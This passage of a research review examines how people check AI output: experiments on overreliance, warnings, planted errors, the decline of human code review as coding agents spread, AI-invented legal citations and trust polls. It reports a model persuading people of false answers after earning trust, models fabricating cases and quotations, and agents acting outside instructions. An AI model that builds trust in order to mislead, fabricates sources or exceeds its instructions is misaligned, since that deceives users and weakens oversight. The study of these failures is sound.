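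Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was wrong, sensible delegation cannot explain the result, but participants did not know it was wrong. When the researchers tried several leading models on the same questions, all of them failed on the hardest but often got the others right. Someone used to good answers about films therefore had some reason to expect another. The experiments show how easily a bad adviser can mislead people who expect a good one, but they do not show that those people were foolish to ask.

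Shaw and Nave call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender". In 2026 experiments summarized by Marcoccia and colleagues, they secretly varied an AI's accuracy. They found that people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after errors. Neither rewards nor time pressure removed the effect.

People notice some AI errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two most likely answers rejected its suggestion about 39% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time.

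A good record can make people easier to mislead. In an experiment by Jones and Bergen, participants had five conversations with a language model about questions in science, logic and probability, and learned the correct answer after each. When the model argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, participants' confidence moved toward that answer by about 46 points if the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, and by about 23 points if it had been right in two. The gap is uncertain because these two comparisons included only 45 people and the last question was always one they had been unsure about. But the result fits the strategy of the exploiter in the game-theory models, which behaves well until its partner relaxes.

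### Complacency or a sensible saving

A person who checks only when it is worth the effort will still miss some errors, so a missed error does not prove complacency. An observer has to know how much effort another check would have taken, and what she could have expected to gain from it, before calling her complacent.

Checking can also be worth less to the person who does it than to the person who bears the loss. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of at most about 60 cents for each of the 32 applications that counted, while an extra minute of work was worth 67 cents at their average rate of $40.25 an hour. Skimming was probably sensible for a recruiter, but a firm that interviews the wrong engineer loses far more than 60 cents. The bookkeeper's case has the same conflict, because she does the tedious work and her employer loses the $5,000.

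Putting money at stake made Marcoccia's participants consult the AI less, about 4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and raised their accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%. Some could therefore do better when money depended on it, which suggests that they had been saving effort. Saving effort does not explain why they kept answering questions at a loss.

The 1993 flight simulation is better evidence of complacency in the strict sense. People who are saving effort sensibly should respond to how often a system fails, but the participants responded to whether its reliability changed, and they missed failures even when reliability was constantly low. A fuller test would raise a tool's error rate halfway through, give users a visible hint such as an update notice, and see who starts checking again. Only users who had been saving effort sensibly would do so.

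### Making people think first

Some remedies, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make people reason for themselves before they see or accept the AI's answer. A system may require users to commit to their own answer first, or it may delay its suggestion. The idea is that people who already have an answer will notice when the AI's differs and will have to decide why.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that force people to think. De Jong (2026) recounts in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that these designs reduced overreliance on average. The benefit was greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. De Jong and colleagues later found a similar pattern. In their study, people engaged with the exercise when they felt able to work out the answer and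 otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. These designs may therefore help least with questions that are too hard for users, which is where users most need help.

Committing to an answer first is also a weak defence against an AI that argues back. Everyone in Jones and Bergen's experiments answered the questions and rated their confidence before talking to the model, but when they got no feedback, the consistently wrong model still often persuaded them. No group skipped this step, so the experiments can't show whether it helped a little.

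In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who saw two candidate answers improved on questions the model got right but not meaningfully on those it got wrong. Other participants, who solved smaller parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers, did not show this imbalance.

All of this takes time. If answering first adds 30 seconds to each of 1,000 invoices, the bookkeeper spends more than eight extra hours, which costs her firm about $330 at $40 an hour. If those invoices contain two $5,000 errors, the firm recovers that cost if her catch rate rises by just over 3 percentage points. If each error cost only $50, answering first would lose money even if she caught both.

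### Explanations and stated uncertainty

An explanation should make a wrong answer easier to recognize, but it does so only if checking the explanation takes less effort than redoing the task. A bookkeeper can check "The total comes from line 14 of the invoice" in seconds, but she can't quickly check "The amount is consistent with this supplier's usual pricing," which sounds just as good. De Jong cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which users weighed the effort of working through an explanation against its expected benefit.

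Another problem is that language models write fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answers were wrong. It also cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse. An explanation that helps people accept right answers can also make them catch fewer wrong ones, and a study that reports only average accuracy may not show this.

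Stated uncertainty works differently, by showing people which outputs to check. Suppose the invoice tool marks 50 of 1,000 payments as doubtful, and these contain 80% of its errors. At an overall error rate of 0.2%, checking every payment would cost more than it saves. But about 3% of the doubtful payments are wrong, so a $20 check on each saves about $144 on average.

The saving depends on the tool being uncertain about the payments it gets wrong. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people used informative confidence scores well, but a run of confident errors cost them money long afterwards. De Jong adds that language models tend not to express uncertainty, while people rely heavily on verbal signs of doubt to judge what they hear. If an update causes the invoice tool to make errors with high confidence, the bookkeeper will check the wrong fifty invoices.

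### A standing warning

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness after every exchange. When it estimated that trust was too high, it displayed the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 logged steps. On 26 steps where it estimated that the user was overtrusting, it showed only this warning, and the user's trust score did not change on 21 of them.

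Ding and colleagues conclude that the warning had little effect, but their own figures weaken that conclusion. The chatbot was designed to show no warning when trust and trustworthiness matched. In 29 such steps with no other intervention, the trust score also stayed the same 19 times. An unchanged score after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning had no effect.

The trust score ran from 0 to 1. About 85% of its weight came from whether participants accepted or rejected the chatbot's responses, and the rest came from ratings of their own confidence, the system's reliability and predictability, and the importance of the task. The score did not record whether participants checked the responses, so a participant could have heeded the warning, checked a response, found it correct and accepted it without her score changing.

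The estimate of trustworthiness is even less reliable. It started from the model's result on a general knowledge test, and a hidden observer then raised or lowered it by judging faults and corrections. The observer entered faults before the participant saw the faulty responses, so some of the recorded overtrust comes only from this delay. The researchers say their study describes the system and does not support conclusions about users in general.

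The observer could also have the chatbot correct or explain an answer. In 7 of 11 such steps with overtrusting users, trust rose when it should have fallen. Corrections still narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness each time, because the system counted every correction as evidence that the chatbot had become more trustworthy.

Warning fatigue is another reason to expect little from a warning that never changes. De Jong points to research on how people come to dismiss repeated alerts automatically. Readers also can't use a line that appears under every answer to judge which answers are doubtful. If the chatbot showed the line only under doubtful answers, it would be a form of stated uncertainty, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

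### Feedback and planted errors

Telling people whether the AI was right has a clearer effect. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people could not tell the two apart. Reliance tended to start high and fall when the model proved wrong, so feedback worked mainly by reducing trust in unhelpful models.

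But someone has to know the correct answer, and if the firm knew it for every invoice, it would not need the tool. Planted errors solve part of this problem, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and immediately telling screeners whether they spotted them.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm adds 20 wrong payments to every 1,000 and, before the money goes out, removes any she misses. The error rate she sees rises from 0.2% to about 2.2%. A payment with an odd supplier name now has a 26% chance of being wrong, up from 3%, so when she follows one up she finds errors often enough to stay interested. The firm also learns how well she checks. If she catches 8 of the 20, her catch rate is probably between 20% and 60%. That estimate is rough, but far better than one based on her two real errors.

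The method has drawbacks. She has to spend time on false problems and may start to reject correct payments, so the firm should count those rejections too. She will also get better at finding the kinds of error her employer thought of, but the next update may introduce other kinds. If the planted errors are too easy to find, she and the firm will both overestimate her ability to catch real ones.

The evidence for using planted errors with AI tools is indirect. The flight simulation suggests that changes in reliability keep people alert, and Jones and Bergen's results suggest that feedback does too. Ding and colleagues planted faults on 25 occasions, but to study reactions rather than to train people, and trust scores stayed the same after 16 of them. An experiment on planted errors would need plenty of correct outputs as well. Marcoccia's AI was almost always wrong, so her participants could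 reject its advice with little risk of error, and the design can't show what harm greater suspicion would do with a good tool.

### Losing the ability to check

These remedies assume that the person could find the error if she looked. De Jong worries that people who rely on AI for long enough may lose that ability, or never acquire it. A doctor who mostly reviews diagnoses suggested by an AI gets less practice at making her own. The recruiters' results partly support this worry, since the recruiters who improved on the weaker AI were the experienced ones, who had learned the job without it.

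There is little direct evidence of lost skill. De Jong cites a review of AI and skill loss in medicine that raises the concern across several specialities. He also cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model outperformed them. The trial does not show that the doctors became worse at their work. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about how well they had done, and most participants sent only a single prompt. People who overestimate their own work have less reason to check it, but this overconfidence was also observed within one experiment.

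Studies of longer use have found mixed results. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players who received AI feedback and found that some improved while others stagnated, depending on how they used it. The players chose their own habits, so those who improved may have been better learners to begin with. De Jong notes that other long studies measure whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still do the work without it.

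Remedies that make people think could add to the problem. With repetition, users may learn to answer a reflective prompt without reflecting. If the prompt does work, they may come to reflect only when it appears, and when the tool changes they would lose both the AI and the habit of checking themselves. De Jong also expects commercial pressure against such designs, because a firm that pays staff for speed will prefer a rival tool that gives the same answers without the interruptions.

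To measure the loss of skill, researchers would have to assign people to work with or without AI for months, then test both groups on the same errors without AI. A third group could use the tool but work by hand one day a week. If that group caught as many errors as the people who had never had the tool, an employer would know that staff could keep the skill by giving up a fifth of the time the tool saves.

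## How people check AI in everyday use

In experiments on checking, researchers know which AI outputs are wrong, often because they scripted them. They seldom know this when they study people at their ordinary work, so they have to use records that companies and courts keep for other purposes. These records cover many more people than experiments do, over months or years, with real jobs and money at stake. Most come from programming, where software logs nearly every step, and from law, where judges explain in public what was wrong with a filing.

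### Approving each step or stepping in

A coding agent is an AI system that edits software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sells one called Claude Code. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default. Users could also let it run without approvals and interrupt it if they saw something go wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own logs of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

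Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the AI, but through "active monitoring" rather than by approving each action. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it argues in the same report against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The figures could also mean that users intervene less overall. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once she approves everything automatically, she can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose she used to refuse something in 8% of turns and interrupt another 5%, and now interrupts 9%. Her interruptions have nearly doubled, but the share of turns in which she intervenes has fallen from 13% to 9%.

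People often interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching errors. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17%, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Only the first group clearly includes people who noticed a fault, and it also includes people who had forgotten to mention something.

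Anthropic names two other explanations for the trends. The default setting pushed newcomers towards approving each step, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start, since reaching 750 sessions between mid-September and the report's publication in February took about five sessions a day. In that case, a curve that groups users by experience could rise even if no individual changed their habits.

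Whether stepping in is as good as approving each step depends mostly on whether the user can undo the damage. If an agent takes a wrong turn in a draft, she can stop it ten minutes later and lose only ten minutes of work, but stopping it after it has deleted the only copy of a customer database won't recover the data. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API, the connection other companies' software uses to reach its models, are irreversible. A user could therefore sensibly let an agent do nearly everything without approval, as long as she still approved those few actions. The report does not show whether users make that distinction.

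Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This hints that users are selective rather than accepting everything out of habit, although someone can reject a plan simply because they want something else. A careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate is weak evidence for the announcement's interpretation that many users approve by reflex. Better evidence comes from the company's experiment with planted commands, in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, though none of their own work was at risk.

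Anthropic was using these figures to promote a replacement called "auto mode", in which an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Since 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans start in this mode unless the user has chosen otherwise. Later logs will be harder to interpret, because a user who approves nothing by hand may trust the agent, trust the automated check, or never have looked at the settings.

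### Twice as much code to review

Programmers usually check one another's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague can comment on or approve before someone merges them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

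Human review did not keep up as the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Because volume grew so much, these shares alone don't show how the number of reviews changed. The table therefore gives counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, which are approximate because the shares are rounded.

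| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With a human reviewer's comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With AI review | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more code than before, but the amount of code that no colleague looked at grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The company's reviewers seem to have run short of time, unlike the people in the flight simulator, who grew complacent and stopped looking because the automation had been steady.

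Reviewers were also no less careful with AI-authored code than with other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. However, late in the period, management began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the fall in human review reflects a decision by managers, not individual reviewers' trust.

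Measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the paper treats as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. This is decent evidence that the company did not have a sudden surge in faults that people noticed and undid.

The data on reverts are much weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and people were reading a smaller share of the code. Developers can also fix a fault without reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues cannot tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to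 open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is reassuring but rough evidence, because the data did not link each fix to the code it repaired. Security holes or tangled code that nobody understands could also take far longer than two weeks to cause trouble.

The number of human reviews can drop without raising the revert rate much, even if those reviews are useful. Suppose a human review catches 30% of faulty changes. About 73% of faulty changes get through when people review 89% of all changes, and about 80% get through when they review 68%. If nothing else changed, reverts would rise by about 9%, for example from 2.0% of changes to 2.2%. A small improvement in the AI's code would hide that increase, as would AI reviewers that caught some of the same faults.

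In public software projects, a few people can account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that work on AI, with early 2024 as its baseline. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other people's in early 2024, before they had such agents, at only about 50%.

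*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors who owned none of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite if reviewers were matching their effort to risk. But these contributors may have been making small, obvious fixes, and a colleague can read a change carefully without filing a formal review.

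### Invented cases in court

Logs of coding work cover every pull request but seldom show which ones were faulty. Court records do identify errors, but they don't cover every use of AI in legal work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

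The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI system invented. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill, the database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. The total on 17 May had been 1,455, so the database grew by about five cases a day between those dates. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives an undated figure of more than 2,293, which is probably more recent.

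This growth may reflect wider use of AI rather than more careless lawyers. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share with text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If people checked AI-assisted filings as well as they did in 2023, an eighteenfold rise in use would produce about eighteen times as many invented citations. The database's growth rate has risen by a roughly similar factor. A July 2025 headline that Charlotin lists put the total at 160, or about 6 cases a month since the first in April 2023. Since then he has added about 130 a month. Some of those are older decisions that readers sent in, and judges may also have become better at spotting fakes.

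Increased use can explain a rising count, but not why people still file briefs without looking up the cases. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, the software developer Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that the story of the first lawyers would "inoculate" others, a hope he had come to think naive. Penalties have risen too. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

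Lawyers who file unchecked AI output can't plausibly blame unclear rules. They have long been responsible for the accuracy of what they file, whoever or whatever drafted it. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised them, in Formal Opinion 512, to understand an AI tool's capabilities and limits and to verify its output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. New York added a model rule, effective in June 2026, that individual judges may adopt. It requires anyone who files a document, including people who represent themselves, to review it carefully and independently confirm that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that review.

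Williams, who works for the New York courts, argues that people can't decide how much to check an AI tool's output without knowing how often it is wrong, how serious the errors are, and how easily a reader can notice them. Studies he cites found that general-purpose models got 58% to 82% of case-law questions wrong, and that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. These figures apply to the tools tested at the time, and the studies did not grade how serious the errors were or how easily a lawyer could catch them. Williams says that legal institutions, lacking this information, rely on training, checklists and duties to review.

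Williams's argument is sound for much legal work but does little to explain invented citations. A lawyer does not need to know a tool's error rate to look up a case, and Williams describes citation checking as a defined task with good software to support it. The lack of evidence on error rates matters more when an AI draft leaves out a decision that should control the outcome. Nothing in the draft reveals the omission, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Judges probably miss many such omissions too, in which case the database mostly records the errors that were easiest to catch.

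A rough calculation suggests that checking AI citations is worth a lawyer's time. Suppose looking up a citation takes two minutes, or $10 of the lawyer's time at $300 an hour, the AI invents 2% of its citations, and courts notice half of the inventions. With a fine of $1,000, each check saves $10 on average, so it breaks even. With the Oregon penalty, each check saves more than $1,000. An invented citation can also damage the lawyer's reputation and the client's case, so checking is worthwhile even at the lower fine. Lawyers who skip it must either think that invented citations are much rarer than this or not be thinking about the odds at all.

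Charlotin's explanation is that AI is "too good — but not perfect", as laboratory work on complacency would also suggest. He adds, in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that legal citations follow a fixed format that AI systems easily imitate. No lawyer knows every past case, so an invented case looks like any other unfamiliar one. Time pressure makes the problem worse. Publicity within the profession also does less to warn people without lawyers, who accounted for three of the five cases in the database from 14 April to 22 June 2023.

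A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows that people may fail to check AI output even after a direct warning. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft that Claude had written for a lawyer. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000, and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The lawyer apparently treated Claude's second answer as a check on the first, as the lawyers in *Mata* had done with ChatGPT's copies of decisions. Checking an independent source, such as a legal database, would have exposed the fabrications in both cases.

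### Six months in one institute

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) studied how people's checking changes as they get used to AI, which the court database does not show. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, they surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute of technology in three waves over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first wave to 95.7% in the third.

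These percentages are 11 of 21 people in the first wave and 22 of 23 in the third. The second wave had 36 participants, so at least 15 of them were new, and at least 13 had dropped out by the third. People who liked AI may have been more willing to keep answering the questionnaire. The study had no comparison group or statistical tests, and its participants were volunteers from a university where AI use was already common. Its authors present the results as exploratory.

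The participants also tried four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. As the problems got harder, the share of right answers fell from 95.2% to 81.0%, then 66.7%, then 47.8%. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, though they were less sure that they could prove their answer. Hümmer and colleagues call this a verification bottleneck, because AI makes it easy to get an answer but people still have the harder job of working out whether it is correct.

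These figures are weak evidence. The first three accuracy figures correspond to whole numbers of people out of 21 and the last to 11 out of 23, so the same people do not seem to have answered all four problems. The questionnaire asked for confidence only from people who had used ChatGPT on a problem, so part of the gap between confidence and accuracy may come from comparing different people. The study also asked participants whether they could prove an answer, not whether they had tried to. The software company's records are better evidence for a bottleneck because they show work piling up at review across hundreds of developers.

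### Good reasons not to look

A log can show that a bookkeeper approved a payment two seconds after it appeared, but not why. She may have been bored, she may have recognized the usual monthly rent, or she may have known that a colleague compares every payment with the bank statement on Fridays. Programmers may skip a review for similar reasons, such as when automatic tests have already run the new code. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see checks its customers carry out later in their own systems.

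Most logs lack the figures needed to judge whether a check was worth making, and nobody can infer them from the outcome. For example, if a lawyer files a brief without reading it and every citation happens to be real, he does not appear in Charlotin's database, though his decision was no better than that of a colleague whose unread brief contained a fake citation.

A company could learn more by having experts check a random sample of the work nobody reviewed. If they examined 200 unreviewed pull requests and found serious faults in 4, the company could estimate an error rate of roughly 2% and compare the cost of those faults with the cost of reviewing everything. Before telling the developers the result, it should also ask them why no one had looked. To find out what reviews achieve, the company would have to pick at random which changes get a full human review, then count the faults that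 surface in both groups over the following year. Comparing code that people chose to review with code they didn't would not be enough, because they may choose the changes that worry them most.

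## What surveys say about trust and checking

Pollsters can ask people directly how much they trust AI and whether they check it, while researchers working from logs and court records can only infer this. The answers depend on people's memory, their honesty and the wording of the question. Many polls also ask about "AI" in general, so one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a company in the news.

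### More use without more trust

In national polls in April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults the same questions, including how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
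| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll by the public relations firm in five countries, has a margin of error of 3.1 points for national samples of about 1,000 people. A difference of less than about 4 points between two polls of that size could easily be chance, so a one-point fall in trust is not evidence of a real change. The rise in research use is far too large to be chance, though some of it may have come from more people answering the question, since the share who gave no answer about their uses of AI fell from 11% to 4%.

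Programmers' trust in AI tools has fallen while their use of them has grown. The 2025 edition of the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share of respondents who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%. The respondents are not a random sample. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, so a change in who answers could account for part of any trend. Stack Overflow also reworded its AI use question in 2026, so the newest figure for use is hard to compare with earlier ones.

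The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the Bailiwick Express, 66% of them used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, and people were less trusting and more worried than in an earlier study.

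People can use something more without trusting it more, because reliance is not the same as trust. A bookkeeper who still checks every payment benefits from an AI tool if it saves more time than her checks take. Other people use AI because their employer wants them to, like the engineers whose chief technology officer set a target for AI-assisted work.

The fall in programmers' trust could be a good sign if they noticed more errors as they used the tools more often and stopped overestimating them. It would be a bad sign if the tools had become more accurate over the same year and programmers hadn't noticed. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because Stack Overflow asked programmers for their opinions of the tools but didn't test the tools themselves.

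Some of what pollsters record as distrust may have little to do with reliability. A graduate who expects AI to take her job has a reason to resent it, even if she doesn't know whether it reads invoices correctly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, while the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Gallup does not show that one change caused the other. Richard Edelman (2025), writing in Fortune about his firm's poll, also described "a deep sense of unease about the employment effects of the technology".

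### After a summer of incidents

Quinnipiac polled Americans again in September 2026, after a summer of incidents and warnings about "rogue" AI agents, which act outside their instructions. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The larger change, a rise from 44% to 55%, came before that summer. Over that earlier period, the share without an opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4, so much of the rise could have come from people who previously had no opinion.

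Opinion about the pace of AI development seems to have been just as steady. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and nearly two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought so in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

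Pew and Quinnipiac asked about different kinds of trust in AI companies, so their results can't be read as a trend. In February, 59% of Pew's respondents distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People often think worse of executives than of the firms whose products they use, so the 15-point difference doesn't by itself show that the summer's news reduced trust.

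People may have reacted to the incidents even though the figures held steady, because polls six months apart would miss a sharp loss of trust that faded within weeks. An agent's misbehavior in a company's test also shouldn't change everyone's opinion of AI in daily life, since it is little evidence of whether a chatbot gives good cooking advice. It should have more effect on opinions about giving agents free access to important computer systems. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, the highest share for any risk reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Without a spring result for the same question, we can't tell how many already thought so.

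Edelman's main annual survey, *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), covered 33,938 people in 28 countries but ended on 16 November 2025, so it can only serve as a baseline. The best evidence about an incident's effects would come from asking the same people the same questions shortly before and after it, then again a few months later.

### How wording changes the answer

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, programmers' trust in AI depended heavily on the task. The survey ran from June to August and drew about 30,900 responses from 169 countries. Nearly half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6% said they trusted it for important decisions, according to the Japanese news site ITmedia (2026). News reports that cite only one of these figures could give very different impressions of how many programmers trust AI.

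Both answers are reasonable. Someone who can verify the work loses only the time it takes to find and fix a mistake. But if trust means checking less, many people who say they trust AI when they can verify its work may just be content to use a tool whose work is easy to check.

In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked people who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust, but 84% wanted AI to read the scan, alone or with a human. Wanting both can also be sensible, because an AI that is more accurate than a doctor may still be less accurate than the two together if the doctor catches some of its errors. That depends on the doctor knowing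 when to overrule the AI, which the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment often got wrong.

Questions about brands measure a different kind of trust. For *The AI Trust Report* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult asked people how much they trusted named AI brands "to do the right thing", which comes close to Baier's idea of trust as reliance on someone's good will. People may trust a company and its chatbot to different degrees. A customer might admire the chatbot, for example, but suspect the company of misusing her data.

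The choice of answers in a survey can affect its results. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac reported no such middle answer, and 55% of its respondents chose harm in March. Gallup also asked about AI in general, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life. The October poll by ABC and its partners suggests that this difference matters too, because 42% of its respondents called AI good for society and 50% called it good for them personally.

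### What people admit about checking

The study by Gillespie and colleagues has the most direct figures on checking. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that 66% of people said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures don't show how many mistakes came from a failure to check. If both percentages describe the same group, between 22% and 56% of people gave both answers, and even those people may have made their mistakes with output they had checked.

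The Australian results suggest that unchecked reliance on AI and reported mistakes don't always rise together. In a summary by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), a smaller share of workers in Australia than worldwide had relied on AI output without evaluating it (57%), but a slightly larger share reported mistakes (59%). Perhaps people who check more also discover more of their mistakes. A low rate of reported errors, like a low rate of reverted code, may only mean that people aren't checking.

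The 66% figure also doesn't measure how often people skip a check or what is at stake. It includes both an office worker who once accepted a suggested email greeting, and was probably right not to check it, and an accountant who files AI-written tax returns unread. It would be more useful to ask people about the last time they used AI, including what they used it for, what harm a mistake would have done, and what they did before acting on the answer.

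People may also claim to check more than they do. Admitting to careless work is embarrassing, even in an anonymous survey, and "evaluating" an answer can mean anything from comparing it with a source to thinking it sounds right. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but they might well have told a pollster that they had reviewed them.

People may also say that sources matter but not open them, since opening them takes more effort. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 78.7% of respondents said it was important or very important for AI to name its sources when they judged its code or technical answers. Among the wider public, only 4% regularly click through from a chatbot's news answers to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, which covers the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report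 2026. The two surveys cover different groups, and programmers may be more diligent than news readers, so the figures don't show how often people who say sources matter open them. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells "verified, technical knowledge" to companies that want to make AI more trustworthy.

### News and trust

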